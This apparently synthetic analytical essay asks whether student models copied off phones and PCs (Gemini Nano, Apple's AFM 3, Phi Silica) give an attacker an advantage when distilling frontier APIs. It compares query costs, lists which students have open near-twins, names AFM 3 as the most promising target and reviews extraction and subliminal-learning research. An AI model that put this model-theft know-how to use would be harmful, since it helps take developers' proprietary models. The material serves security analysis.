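# Extracted on-device student models as a starting point for distilling frontier APIs

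## How distillation through an API works and why the starting model matters

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually much smaller, and developers use distillation to make language models that can run on phones, on laptops and in browsers. Some of the students they ship learned from a large model that stays on the developer's servers and that the public can reach only through an API, a paid interface that takes a prompt and returns an answer. The student itself is stored on hardware the customer controls.

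Anyone who copies the student's weights off a device could train the copy further by sending prompts to the teacher and using its answers as training data. They could instead download an open model, such as Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and train that on the same answers. It is unclear whether starting from the extracted student would produce a better model or cost less. No published experiment appears to have compared the two starting points directly, so the arguments on both sides rely on indirect evidence.

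### What training changes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again.

The weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities. Even a model small enough for a phone often has billions of them. Training means adjusting the weights, so anyone who has a copy of them can run the model and keep training it, even without the developer's consent.

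Pretraining comes first and costs by far the most. The model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and so picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to bring out a particular behaviour, such as following instructions or working through mathematics. API distillation is fine-tuning on examples generated by somebody else's model. Neither attacker pays for pretraining, because the starting model is already pretrained.

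### Three forms of distillation

The simplest form treats the teacher's answers as a textbook. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced it for machine translation: they ran a large translation model over their training sentences, kept its best output for each, and trained a small model on the results as if human translators had written them. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_L$ for the tokens of the teacher's answer, and $q_\theta$ for the probabilities of a student with weights $\theta$. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss:

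$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The teacher's next token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the student gave it 0.01. Training therefore corrects the student most strongly where it rated the teacher's choice unlikely, so a starting model whose outputs already resemble the teacher's needs less correction. This form of distillation suits an API because it needs only the teacher's text.

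A teacher's probabilities carry more information than its words. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the example of an image classifier looking at a BMW. The classifier may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for "carrot", and the difference tells a student something about how the teacher generalises. On a standard test of handwritten digits, their small network made 146 errors when trained alone and 74 when it also matched the probabilities of a large network, which itself made 67. For language models, the student does this matching at every position in the text. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's distribution $p$ and its own, summed over every token $v$ in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

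$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\theta) = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{q_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as the student neglects tokens that the teacher favours. These two forms are closer than they look. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, proved that training on text sampled from the teacher is a random estimate of this same KL objective. An attacker who gets only text is still aiming at the same target. Each answer is a noisier pointer to it, so it takes more of them. (Providers differ on whether their APIs return probabilities at all.)

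On-policy distillation changes who writes the text. A student trained only on the teacher's writing practises in contexts the teacher produced, but in use it has to continue its own writing. One early slip can carry it into territory that its training never covered. So here the student writes an answer $\hat{y}$, and the teacher scores it token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on-policy}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big) \right]$$

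The divergence is called reverse KL because the student's distribution now comes first. The least demanding version needs only the teacher's log-probability for each token the student wrote. Other versions need more from the teacher. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), for example, compares the two models on 16 candidate tokens at each position. All of these versions require the teacher to score text it did not write, which is not possible through an API that returns only the teacher's own text.

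Where scoring is available, on-policy distillation can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes training Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with teacher-written answers, which brought it to 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. On-policy training then raised the score to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. The company estimated that reaching 70% with text alone would have taken about 2 million prompts in total, but it extrapolated that figure from a trend rather than measuring it. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, lists technical reports from the Qwen, MiMo, GLM and DeepSeek teams that describe on-policy methods. A laboratory that runs its own teacher can read any of its probabilities, but an API user may receive only text.

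### One round of API distillation

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) describes an attacker who can submit prompts to a target model and read its outputs, within a query budget. The attacker first chooses prompts that exercise the wanted skills, say several hundred thousand programming problems. Software submits them and stores each prompt with the target model's answer. The attacker then fine-tunes the starting model on those pairs, normally with the cross-entropy loss above, and tests it on problems left out of the training set. The attacker can use weak results to choose prompts for another round.

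*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports the results of fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on reasoning text from three commercial models. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 0.76% to 51.75% with text from Gemini 3 Flash, 53.57% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.78% with GPT-5.4 mini. Training on questions and final answers alone gave a score of only 3.43%, so most of the gain came from the worked reasoning.

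The untrained model scored below 1% on grade-school arithmetic, so it was probably failing to lay out a solution at all, and some of the gain may come from learning to do so. A better-prepared starting model would have had less to gain in this way. The teacher's reasoning helped much less on MATH, a harder benchmark, where training on the same commercial text raised the model's score to between 12% and 16%, compared with 11.25% from training on questions and final answers alone.

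### The same answers, different starting weights

In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an approximate test of how much the starting model matters when the teacher's answers stay the same. They had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, answer 80,000 programming questions, then trained two versions of one small model on the answers: Qwen3-8B-Base, which had only been pretrained, and Qwen3-8B, which had also been through its developer's full fine-tuning.

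On OJBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the finished model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 18.75% to 8.73%, while the base model improved to about 7.3% after the same training, according to the paper's figures. Qwen3-8B's large lead shrank to between one and two points because heavy training on an unfamiliar teacher's text wiped out most of the ability it started with.

Huang and colleagues argue that training went into making the finished model unlearn its own style. They separate capability tokens, such as code and numbers, from style tokens, such as "wait" and "but". When they trained on answers that combined capability tokens from GPT-OSS-120B with style tokens from Qwen3-8B, the OJBench score rose to 25.43%. The mixed answers beat the raw ones by about 17 points with GPT-OSS-120B as teacher, but by only about one point with a larger Qwen3 model as teacher. A student related to its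 teacher seems to lose much less from training on the teacher's raw text. This favours the extracted student, which has already learned from the teacher's outputs.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that on-policy distillation works when the student and teacher already favour similar tokens and the teacher can offer something the student has not met in training. In one comparison, two teachers of similar strength trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter student. The teacher whose likely tokens initially overlapped more with the student's produced the better result, and the other never caught up, even after the overlaps had converged. An extracted student should meet the similarity condition, but the teacher may have little new to offer it because it was already distilled from that teacher. These results concern on-policy training,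 and it is not obvious that they carry over to an attacker who can get only text from the teacher.

### Two measures of advantage

The comparison is between two attackers who differ only in their starting weights. They query the same teacher with the same prompts and budget, use the same training method and evaluate their models on the same test. Evidence that an extracted student beats an untrained open model, or that API distillation improves an extracted student, doesn't show which starting weights lead to a better model after distillation.

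One way for the extracted student to win is to need fewer queries. Let $N_{\text{ext}}(S)$ and $N_{\text{open}}(S)$ be the numbers of queries with which the extracted and the open start reach a score $S$. The query ratio is

$$R(S) = \frac{N_{\text{ext}}(S)}{N_{\text{open}}(S)}$$

and a value below 1 favours the extracted start. The other way to win is to end up higher when queries are plentiful. The score gap is the extracted start's score minus the open start's after so many queries that further ones barely help either.

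Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Queries | Open start | Extracted start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 42% |
| 600,000 | 57% | 60% |
| 800,000 | 60% | 62% |
| 2,000,000 | 68% | 66% |
| 5,000,000 | 73% | 67% |

To reach 60%, the open start needs 800,000 queries and the extracted one 600,000, so the query ratio is 0.75. At one cent per query, a price that is also invented, the extracted student saves $2,000 of the $8,000 that the open start would cost. After 5 million queries, however, the extracted student is six points behind the open one. It is the cheaper choice for an attacker who wants 60% but unsuitable for one who wants 70%, a score it never reaches in this example, so a query ratio means little without a target score.

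*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) also held performance fixed and counted data. Hernandez and colleagues compared models pretrained on ordinary text with untrained models of the same size, and measured how much extra Python code the untrained ones needed to catch up. For one small model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining was equivalent to roughly a thousand times that amount. The benefit shrank as the amount of Python grew, and with plenty of it, the smallest models did better without pretraining. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, meaning that earlier training had left the weights hard to change. They did not try to fix the problem through tuning, and they warned that large models might behave differently. Comparing pretrained models with untrained ones is also a far more extreme contrast than comparing two competent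 small models. Still, the results show that a starting model's advantage can become a disadvantage as the amount of training data grows.

Small leads can also look large when counted in queries. In the Thinking Machines run, after the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, the score rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The company estimates that gaining ten more points took five times as many prompts. If two starting models followed parallel lines with that slope, two points apart, the leader would need 28% fewer prompts to reach any given score ($5^{-0.2} \approx 0.72$). Two points is less than one problem on AIME'24, which has thirty, so a query ratio of 0.75 can correspond to a near-tie on the test.

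### Capability and fidelity

The test could measure how well the copy performs the task or how closely its outputs match the target's. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) called the first property accuracy and the second fidelity, though capability is a more natural word than accuracy for language models. Fidelity is the probability that the copy and target give the same output on an input drawn from a chosen distribution. The two goals conflict whenever the target makes mistakes, because a faithful copy should reproduce mistakes that a capable copy should avoid.

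A student that scores as high as its teacher may still disagree with it on many problems. If each solves 70 problems out of 100, they may have as few as 40 solved problems in common. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, trained Qwen and Llama students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on larger teachers. On mathematics, they found no statistically significant correlation between a student's score and how often its answers matched the teacher's. They also found that good students often did not reproduce the teacher's reasoning, although their measure counts overlapping wording and would mark down a student that took the same steps in different words. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports a setting with image classifiers in which adding more distillation data made the student agree with its teacher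 more but score worse on the test.

An extracted student could therefore start well ahead on fidelity, already sharing the teacher's phrasing, refusal habits and some of its errors, but with little or no lead in capability. The value of this head start depends on the attacker's goal. Someone building a cheap coding assistant needs capability, and the teacher's manner helps only insofar as it makes further training go more smoothly, as the results from Huang and colleagues suggest it might. Jagielski and colleagues also considered an attacker who uses the copy to prepare attacks on the original. That attacker needs fidelity, because inputs that fool a faithful copy are more likely to fool the original too.

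## Which models ship on devices and which open models resemble them

An attacker can only copy a student that somebody has shipped, and in late 2026 the obvious candidates come from Google, Apple and Microsoft. Some of these students have a near-twin, an open model whose weights the developer started from when building the student. An attacker who can download the near-twin has little reason to copy the student. The head start that a copied student gives in imitating its teacher is also of little use if outsiders can't query that teacher for more answers.

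### Google's Gemini Nano

Gemini Nano is the small model that Google supplies with Android and Chrome. Google's December 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models described two Nano models, distilled from larger Gemini models and quantised to 4 bits per weight, meaning that the weights were stored less precisely to save space. The larger, Nano-2, had 3.25 billion parameters (weights). Trail of Bits' *Understanding Apple’s On-Device and Server Foundation Models release* (2024) put it in the same class as Apple's and Microsoft's small models of the time. Later generations include nano-v2 and nano-v3, the second of which runs on the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 phones, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year*.

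Gemini Nano 4, the newest generation, closely resembles the open model Gemma 4. McCullough (2026), writing for Google in *Gemma 4*, says that Gemma 4 "is the base model" for Nano 4 and that Nano had already reached more than 140 million devices. 9to5Google matches the two sizes of Nano 4, Fast and Full, to Gemma 4 E2B and E4B respectively. The "E" stands for effective parameters, a count that leaves out the embedding layer, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary (ndurner, *Notes on Google Gemma 4*). Google releases Gemma 4 under the Apache licence, which lets anyone download it, train it further and redistribute the result. In April 2026 Google expected phones with Nano 4 to arrive later in the year.

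The April posts say little about what a copy of Nano 4 would give an attacker that the free Gemma 4 download does not. In *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, Chou and Chang (2026) mention only "additional performance optimizations" and promise developers that code written for Gemma 4 will work on Nano 4 unchanged. Google's figures of up to four times the speed and up to 60% less battery use compare Nano 4 with earlier versions of Nano, not with Gemma 4. McCullough writes that Google optimised Nano 4 for "performance and quality", and improving quality could have involved some extra training, but none of the posts mentions training Nano 4 on further Gemini outputs.

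If Google only compressed Gemma 4 and tuned it for phone chips, the extracted copy is a less precise version of a model the attacker could have downloaded for free. If Google also trained it further on Gemini's answers, the copy also contains what it learned from them, but nobody outside Google can tell how much.

Gemma may be a student of Gemini. Google reported that it trained Gemma 3 by distillation but did not name the teacher, and the April posts name no teacher for Gemma 4 either. If Google used a Gemini model both times, anyone who wants a small student of Gemini as a starting model can download one.

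Chrome's case is less clear. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025, last updated November 2026), the browser tests the computer's graphics processor and then downloads either a larger variant of Nano, with for example 4 billion parameters, or a smaller one with about 2 billion. The model takes up about 4 GB on disk (Android Authority, *How to remove Gemini Nano from Chrome*, 2026). By comparison, Gemma 4 E2B is a 2.54 GB download in Google's iPhone app (Willison, *Google AI Edge Gallery*, 2026). Some Chrome features, such as proofreading, also download LoRA (low-rank adaptation) weights, a small add-on that adjusts the main model for one task.

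Google does not specify which generation of Nano is in Chrome. It replaces the model regularly, and each update is a full download because the weights can differ so much between versions. A copy from Chrome might therefore belong to an older generation that is less closely related to Gemma. When Google released the open Gemma 3n in 2025, it said only that the next Nano would share its architecture, and models with the same architecture can have entirely different weights.

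### Apple's models of 2026 and their link to Gemini

Apple announced its third generation of Apple Foundation Models, or AFM 3, in June 2026. Two of the five models run on customers' devices. Apple describes AFM 3 Core as a dense model of 3 billion parameters, meaning that it uses all of its weights to produce every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The full model is kept in flash storage. For each prompt, a small dense block selects groups of weights, known as experts, to load into working memory alongside a set that is always active. It updates the selection periodically while generating the answer.

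Apple built all five models "in collaboration with Google", but the phrase does not specify Google's contribution, which could range from advice to weights. Apple's written account of the training lists synthetic data among the sources without naming the model that generated it, and does not mention Gemini outputs. A January disclosure (Apple, 2026), which predates AFM 3, is no more specific about the synthetic data Apple uses in fine-tuning.

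Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, gave the clearest statement in a talk to journalists on 8 June. He said that "all of these" models were custom built for Apple's chips, trained on proprietary data with reinforcement learning, and "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models". MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) interpreted this as referring to four models, including both of the on-device ones. AppleInsider gave the same account. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* instead interpreted the announcements to mean that the cloud models were refined with Gemini, and suggested only as a guess that Core Advanced was distilled.

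Apple's own text supports the first reading. It describes four models as purpose-built for Apple silicon: Core, Core Advanced, a general server model and an image model. The fifth, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Subramanya's remark about custom building for Apple's chips fits those four, but not the cloud models as a group. So the on-device models very probably trained on Gemini outputs, although the evidence is one spoken sentence that reached the public through reporters. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, extends the claim to all five models but relies on the same talk.

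How much Gemini contributed to the models is harder to judge. "Refined" could describe a light finishing stage or a large share of the fine-tuning, and Subramanya did not say whether Apple received text or probabilities. Apple reports that human graders preferred AFM 3 Core's answers on 45.6% of prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3%. But Apple also expanded its pretraining and reinforcement learning between the two generations, so these results don't isolate Gemini's contribution.

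It is also uncertain whether the public can query the Gemini model that taught AFM 3. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said at the same event that Apple uses "none of the models that Google deploys to their customers". He was mainly reassuring people about privacy, and may have meant only the models that answer users' requests. But Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) interpreted his remark to mean that the Google models Apple relies on are different from the ones Google uses itself. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Apple would have access to a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, according to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, another DeepLearning.AI article. An attacker who pays for Gemini today may be querying a model closely related to AFM 3's teacher rather than the teacher itself.

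### What AFM 3 shares with Google's open models

Apple says all the AFM 3 models "shared a common initial foundation before specializing". The plainest interpretation is that Apple pretrained one set of weights and then reshaped it into different models, such as a small dense one and a large sparse one. Apple did something similar in 2025, when it expanded a dense model into one with many experts. The phrase could also refer to shared data and an early training recipe, which fits better with a family that includes an image generator. Apple has not said whether Google supplied any part of this foundation.

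Julien Simon (2026), who writes the newsletter The AI Realist, looked for signs of Google's contribution to Core Advanced in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*. He ran the model on a MacBook Pro and, without opening any model file, recorded its disk reads, memory and power use, token counts and answers. He found that its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, has the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3. According to Simon, the tokenizer is the only part of Google's contribution that an outsider can measure.

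Apple's 2025 model had a vocabulary of 150,000 entries, so the company appears to have replaced its own vocabulary with Google's within a year. Apple may have made such a big change because a shared vocabulary lets a developer compare a student's probabilities with a teacher's entry by entry. It may also make an attacker's further training easier, for related reasons. Gemma 3 uses the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.0, according to Google's report on Gemma 3, so the match does not identify Gemma as the source. It also doesn't show where the weights came from, because any developer can adopt a published vocabulary and train a new model on it from scratch. Simon tested only Core Advanced, though AFM 3 Core may well use the same tokenizer, given the common foundation.

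Simon also found that Core Advanced occupies a 4.95 GB file. For 20 billion parameters, that is about 2 bits per weight ($4.95 \times 8 / 20 \approx 2$). Developers usually train models at 16 bits, and compressing them this heavily makes further training harder. Alongside the base model, Apple ships a small adapter for each use, which is a set of extra weights much like Chrome's LoRA add-ons, and separate models that screen requests for safety.

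The extracted copy may be weak at reasoning. Core Advanced came last of the four models that Simon compared on mathematics, and Apple's developer guide lists basic maths, code and logical reasoning as "capabilities to avoid". Apple optimised the model for dictation, speech and light text work on battery-powered devices. An attacker could download an open model that already does better on these tasks, although Core Advanced's low score leaves more room for improvement.

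No open model is known to closely match either AFM 3 model. Gemma is the most similar on present evidence, since it shares Core Advanced's vocabulary and may have a teacher from the same family. In 2024 Trail of Bits guessed that Apple's first on-device model derived from OpenELM, whose weights Apple had published, but noted that the vocabulary sizes did not match. Apple promised a technical report on AFM 3 for later in summer 2026, which might have resolved some of this uncertainty. In late October Simon was still assembling a model card for Core Advanced himself because Apple had not published one.

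### Apple's 2025 model and its private teacher

The on-device model that Apple shipped a year earlier is also a student, but Apple kept its teacher in-house. Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), says that Apple first trained a dense model of about 3 billion parameters on about 14 trillion tokens. It then expanded that model into the teacher, a larger model with 64 experts, using another trillion tokens of high-quality data. Apple then repeated the last tenth of the small model's training, about 1.4 trillion tokens, with the teacher's probabilities as a target. It compressed the finished student to 2 bits per weight and added adapters to recover some of the lost quality.

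Nobody outside Apple can query that 64-expert model. An attacker could copy the student and train it on answers from Gemini or Claude, but it was not distilled from either of them. For this purpose, the 2025 model is much like any other small model, such as Llama, except that its file format is less convenient.

Apple also let outside developers train this student. The toolkit described in Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* includes the model's files, and members of Apple's developer programme could download it after accepting the terms. Training updates only a small adapter and leaves the original weights frozen. As a rough guide, Apple suggested 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. This is useful evidence that a shipped student can learn new skills, though teaching an adapter a narrow task falls far short of matching a frontier model.

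A developer complained on Apple's forum, in *backDeploy SystemLanguageModel.tokenCount*, that the licence allows the toolkit's tokenizer to be used only for training adapters. Apple has also stopped updating the toolkit, and its last version does not work with the 2026 operating systems that run AFM 3.

### Microsoft's Phi Silica

Microsoft introduced Phi Silica in 2024 for Windows PCs with a dedicated AI processor. It has 3.3 billion parameters, and Microsoft described it as a derivative of Phi-3.5-mini, whose weights anyone can download. As with Nano 4, the attacker can get a closely related model for free. In its report on the later Phi-4, Microsoft wrote that earlier Phi models had largely distilled the abilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI sold through its API. An attacker targeting OpenAI's current models would be querying much later descendants of GPT-4, and could start from Phi-3.5-mini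 without copying anything off a PC.

### Which students are worth copying

| Shipped student | Parameters | Teacher | Vocabulary | Stored form | Nearest open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano 4 (Fast and Full) | About 2 and 4 billion, without embeddings | Unknown, perhaps a Gemini model | Presumably Gemma 4's | Unknown | Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, its base models |
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | About 2 or 4 billion | Larger Gemini models for the first Nano; unknown for this version | Unknown | About 4 GB on disk | Some version of Gemma, depending on the generation |
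| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | Very probably a Gemini model | Unknown | Quantised, number of bits unknown | No near-twin |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, 1 to 4 billion active | Very probably a Gemini model | 262,144 entries, as in Gemma 3 | 4.95 GB, about 2 bits per weight | No near-twin; Gemma has the same vocabulary |
| Apple's 2025 model | About 3 billion | Apple's private 64-expert model | 150,000 entries | 2 bits per weight | No near-twin |
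| Phi Silica | 3.3 billion | Largely GPT-4 | Presumably Phi-3.5-mini's | Quantised | Phi-3.5-mini |

For Nano 4 and Phi Silica, the two attackers would start from nearly the same weights, so the query ratio should be close to 1, and compression could push it above 1, putting the attacker who copied the student at a disadvantage. Only substantial extra training by Google or Microsoft, on top of the open model, would change that. No open model closely resembles Apple's 2025 model, but an attacker can't get more answers from its teacher, so whatever it gained from imitating that teacher has no obvious use in distilling a different one.

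That leaves AFM 3 as the most promising case for copying, because its weights have no known open equivalent, the models were very probably trained on Gemini's outputs, and Google sells access to Gemini. The attacker would still be assuming that the Gemini on sale resembles the Gemini used to train Apple's models, which nobody outside the two companies has been able to check. Chrome's Nano could be a second such case if it belongs to an older generation that no Gemma model closely resembles.

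## The view that a shipped student gives an attacker a head start

Anyone who copies AFM 3 Core has weights that no open release matches, and Apple very probably refined those weights on Gemini's answers. The copy should therefore have an advantage if the attacker trains it on more answers bought from Gemini. A student tends to use phrasing similar to its teacher's and to set out its reasoning in a similar order, and it may share the teacher's vocabulary too. The attacker would have to use some of the purchased answers to teach those habits to another developer's open model, but can use nearly all of them to train the copy in skills it still lacks.

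Nobody appears to have made this argument in print. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and listed what an attacker might know or hold: the target's training data, its outputs, its architecture, and pretrained models to start from. The list does not include a smaller model distilled from the target. Support for the argument comes from research on other problems, and none of those researchers drew this conclusion about models copied off phones.

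### What the developer has already paid for

On text sampled from the teacher, a student's average loss per token splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\log q_\theta(y)\right] = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\theta)$$

The first part, the entropy $H(p)$, measures how unpredictable the teacher's choices are. Training the student can reduce only the second part, the divergence between teacher and student. The developer's distillation has already reduced this divergence, so a shipped student should start with a lower loss than an unrelated model of similar ability.

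A developer can also afford far more of this training than an outsider. Apple trained its 2025 on-device model against its teacher's probabilities for about 1.4 trillion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per answer, an attacker would need 1.4 billion API queries to collect that much text. Those queries would cost $14 million at the invented price of one cent each used earlier, and the API might not return probabilities. This figure only illustrates how large a developer's contribution can be, because nobody outside the two companies knows how much Gemini output went into AFM 3.

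An extracted student can start at a lower loss than an unrelated student without learning faster. If both follow the same learning curve and the extracted student starts further along it, the attacker skips the early queries and then progresses at the slower pace of the later ones. The stronger claim is that the extracted student learns more from each new answer than an unrelated student would.

Research on how surprising a student finds its teacher's text gives this claim some support. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) defines a "perplexity premium" for models that learn to operate websites. Write $y^*$ for the teacher's corrected response, $y$ for the student's own response, and $h$ for what has happened so far. The premium is the extra surprise per token:

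$$\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_t -\log q_\theta(y^*_t \mid h, y^*_{<t}) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t -\log q_\theta(y_t \mid h, y_{<t})$$

The student assigned low probability to raw corrections from a strong teacher, mostly on the tokens in which the teacher explained its reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning concentrates on those tokens because their loss is largest. But they mix the teacher's style with its reasoning, so part of that loss comes from the reasoning the attacker wants to copy. A student that already predicted all of the text well would have nothing to learn from it.

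*Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) links how surprising the training text is to a student with the student's results, in a setting where the student gets only text. It reports training four small models, of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on summaries of legal opinions. Summaries by Qwen3-14B, a larger model of the same family, improved the students' coverage of the key arguments more than summaries by GPT-5-mini or human experts. The Qwen3-14B summaries were also the least surprising to the students before training. The students' perplexity on them, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, ranged from 19.3 for the smallest student to 9.7 for the largest.

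That experiment varied the teacher and kept the students fixed, whereas an attacker has one teacher and must choose a student. Qwen3-14B may write summaries that any small model can learn from. Testing this would require training students from several families on both sets of summaries.

There is also a limit to how familiar the text should be, because the teacher still has to add something the student lacks. In *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026), students learned more from the teacher's less surprising reasoning than from a random selection or from the most surprising reasoning. The student's own text was the least surprising, but it lacked diversity and risked holding the student at its current level.

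### Matched attackers in older extraction research

The closest thing to a direct test dates from a time when language models mostly classified text. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) created a victim model by fine-tuning BERT, a language model that Google had published, for a particular task. To attack it, they sent it queries built from Wikipedia text and trained a separate pretrained model on its answers.

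BERT comes in a large and a base version, so the attacker could start from the same public weights as the victim or from different ones. In one task, MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other, SQuAD, the model picks out the passage of a text that answers a question, and the F1 score measures how much that passage overlaps with the right answer.

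| Victim's starting weights | Attacker's starting weights | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8% | 86.1 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3% | 84.2 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7% | 83.0 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5% | 81.2 |

Starting from the same model as the victim seems to have helped the attacker. An attacker with BERT-base did 3.2 points better on MNLI when the victim had also started from BERT-base than when it had started from the stronger BERT-large. But starting from a better model helped more, since an attacker facing a BERT-base victim did better with BERT-large than with BERT-base on both tasks.

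Krishna and colleagues then attacked a BERT-large victim with XLNet-large, a pretrained model of a different design. It scored 89.2 F1 on SQuAD, against 86.1 for an attacker that also used BERT-large. XLNet-large was also 2.2 points better when both models were trained on the task's original data, so most of its lead came from being a stronger model. A network that had never been pretrained as a language model scored only 58.9 with the same Wikipedia queries. Krishna and colleagues concluded that attackers should fine-tune the most powerful model they can get, and that matching the victim's design is "a secondary concern".

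This counts against the head-start view, because the matched attacker started from the same weights as the victim, and a better, unrelated model still beat it. A phone model distilled from Gemini is not that closely related to its teacher. However, a shipped student does have an advantage that BERT lacked, since it has already learned from its teacher, while BERT had learned nothing from the victim's answers before the attack began.

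Studies of image classifiers have found much the same, though one result can mislead. In *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021) used 10,000 queries to copy a classifier that scored 78.4%. Their copy reached 78.1% when it started from public weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and about 20% when it started from random weights. They took this to mean that pretraining shared with the victim amounts to prior knowledge of the victim. But the experiment compared the pretrained weights only with random ones, not with equally good weights that had a different training history.

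Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, add that the photographs used for that pretraining overlapped with the target model's training data. They tried 180 attack set-ups against each of three classifiers and found that copying the target's architecture was not always best. Against one ResNet-34 target, a smaller ResNet-18 reached 82.3% accuracy with 1,000 queries, while a ResNet-34 reached 79.4%. With 45,000 queries, the ResNet-34 did better.

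They found some benefit in following the target's training strategy. When the attacker used artificial images, a small network trained from scratch agreed with targets also trained from scratch on about 68% of test images, but with a pretrained target on only 51%. With real images and 45,000 queries, however, better starting weights again mattered more than resemblance to the target. A pretrained ResNet-34 agreed with the small from-scratch target on 92.0% of test images, slightly more than the 90.6% for an identical small network.

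### Subliminal learning and shared starting weights

Subliminal learning looks like stronger evidence, because here a model's origins seem to determine whether it can learn something at all. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a student on the numbers, which contained no mention of cats, and the student sometimes chose cats when asked for its favourite animal. They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

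Cloud and colleagues backed this up with a theorem about models that share an initialisation, meaning that they start from the same weights. A simplified version takes two lines. Let both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and let a small training step move the teacher by $\Delta\theta_T$. Write $J$ for the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some input change as its weights change. The teacher's outputs on that input then move by about $J\,\Delta\theta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step, of size $\eta$, towards matching those outputs, its weights move by

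$$\Delta\theta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta\theta_T$$

and the overlap between the two movements is

$$\Delta\theta_T^\top \Delta\theta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\,\Delta\theta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction, whatever the input. If the teacher's step made it more likely to express a preference for cats, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers should make the student slightly more likely to do so too.

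*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the shared start matters because it gives both models the same $J$. If the models start from different weights, the student has its own matrix $J_S$ and moves by $\eta\, J_S^\top J_T\, \Delta\theta_T$, so the overlap need not be positive. If the models differ in size, the two movements have different numbers of entries, and the overlap is undefined.

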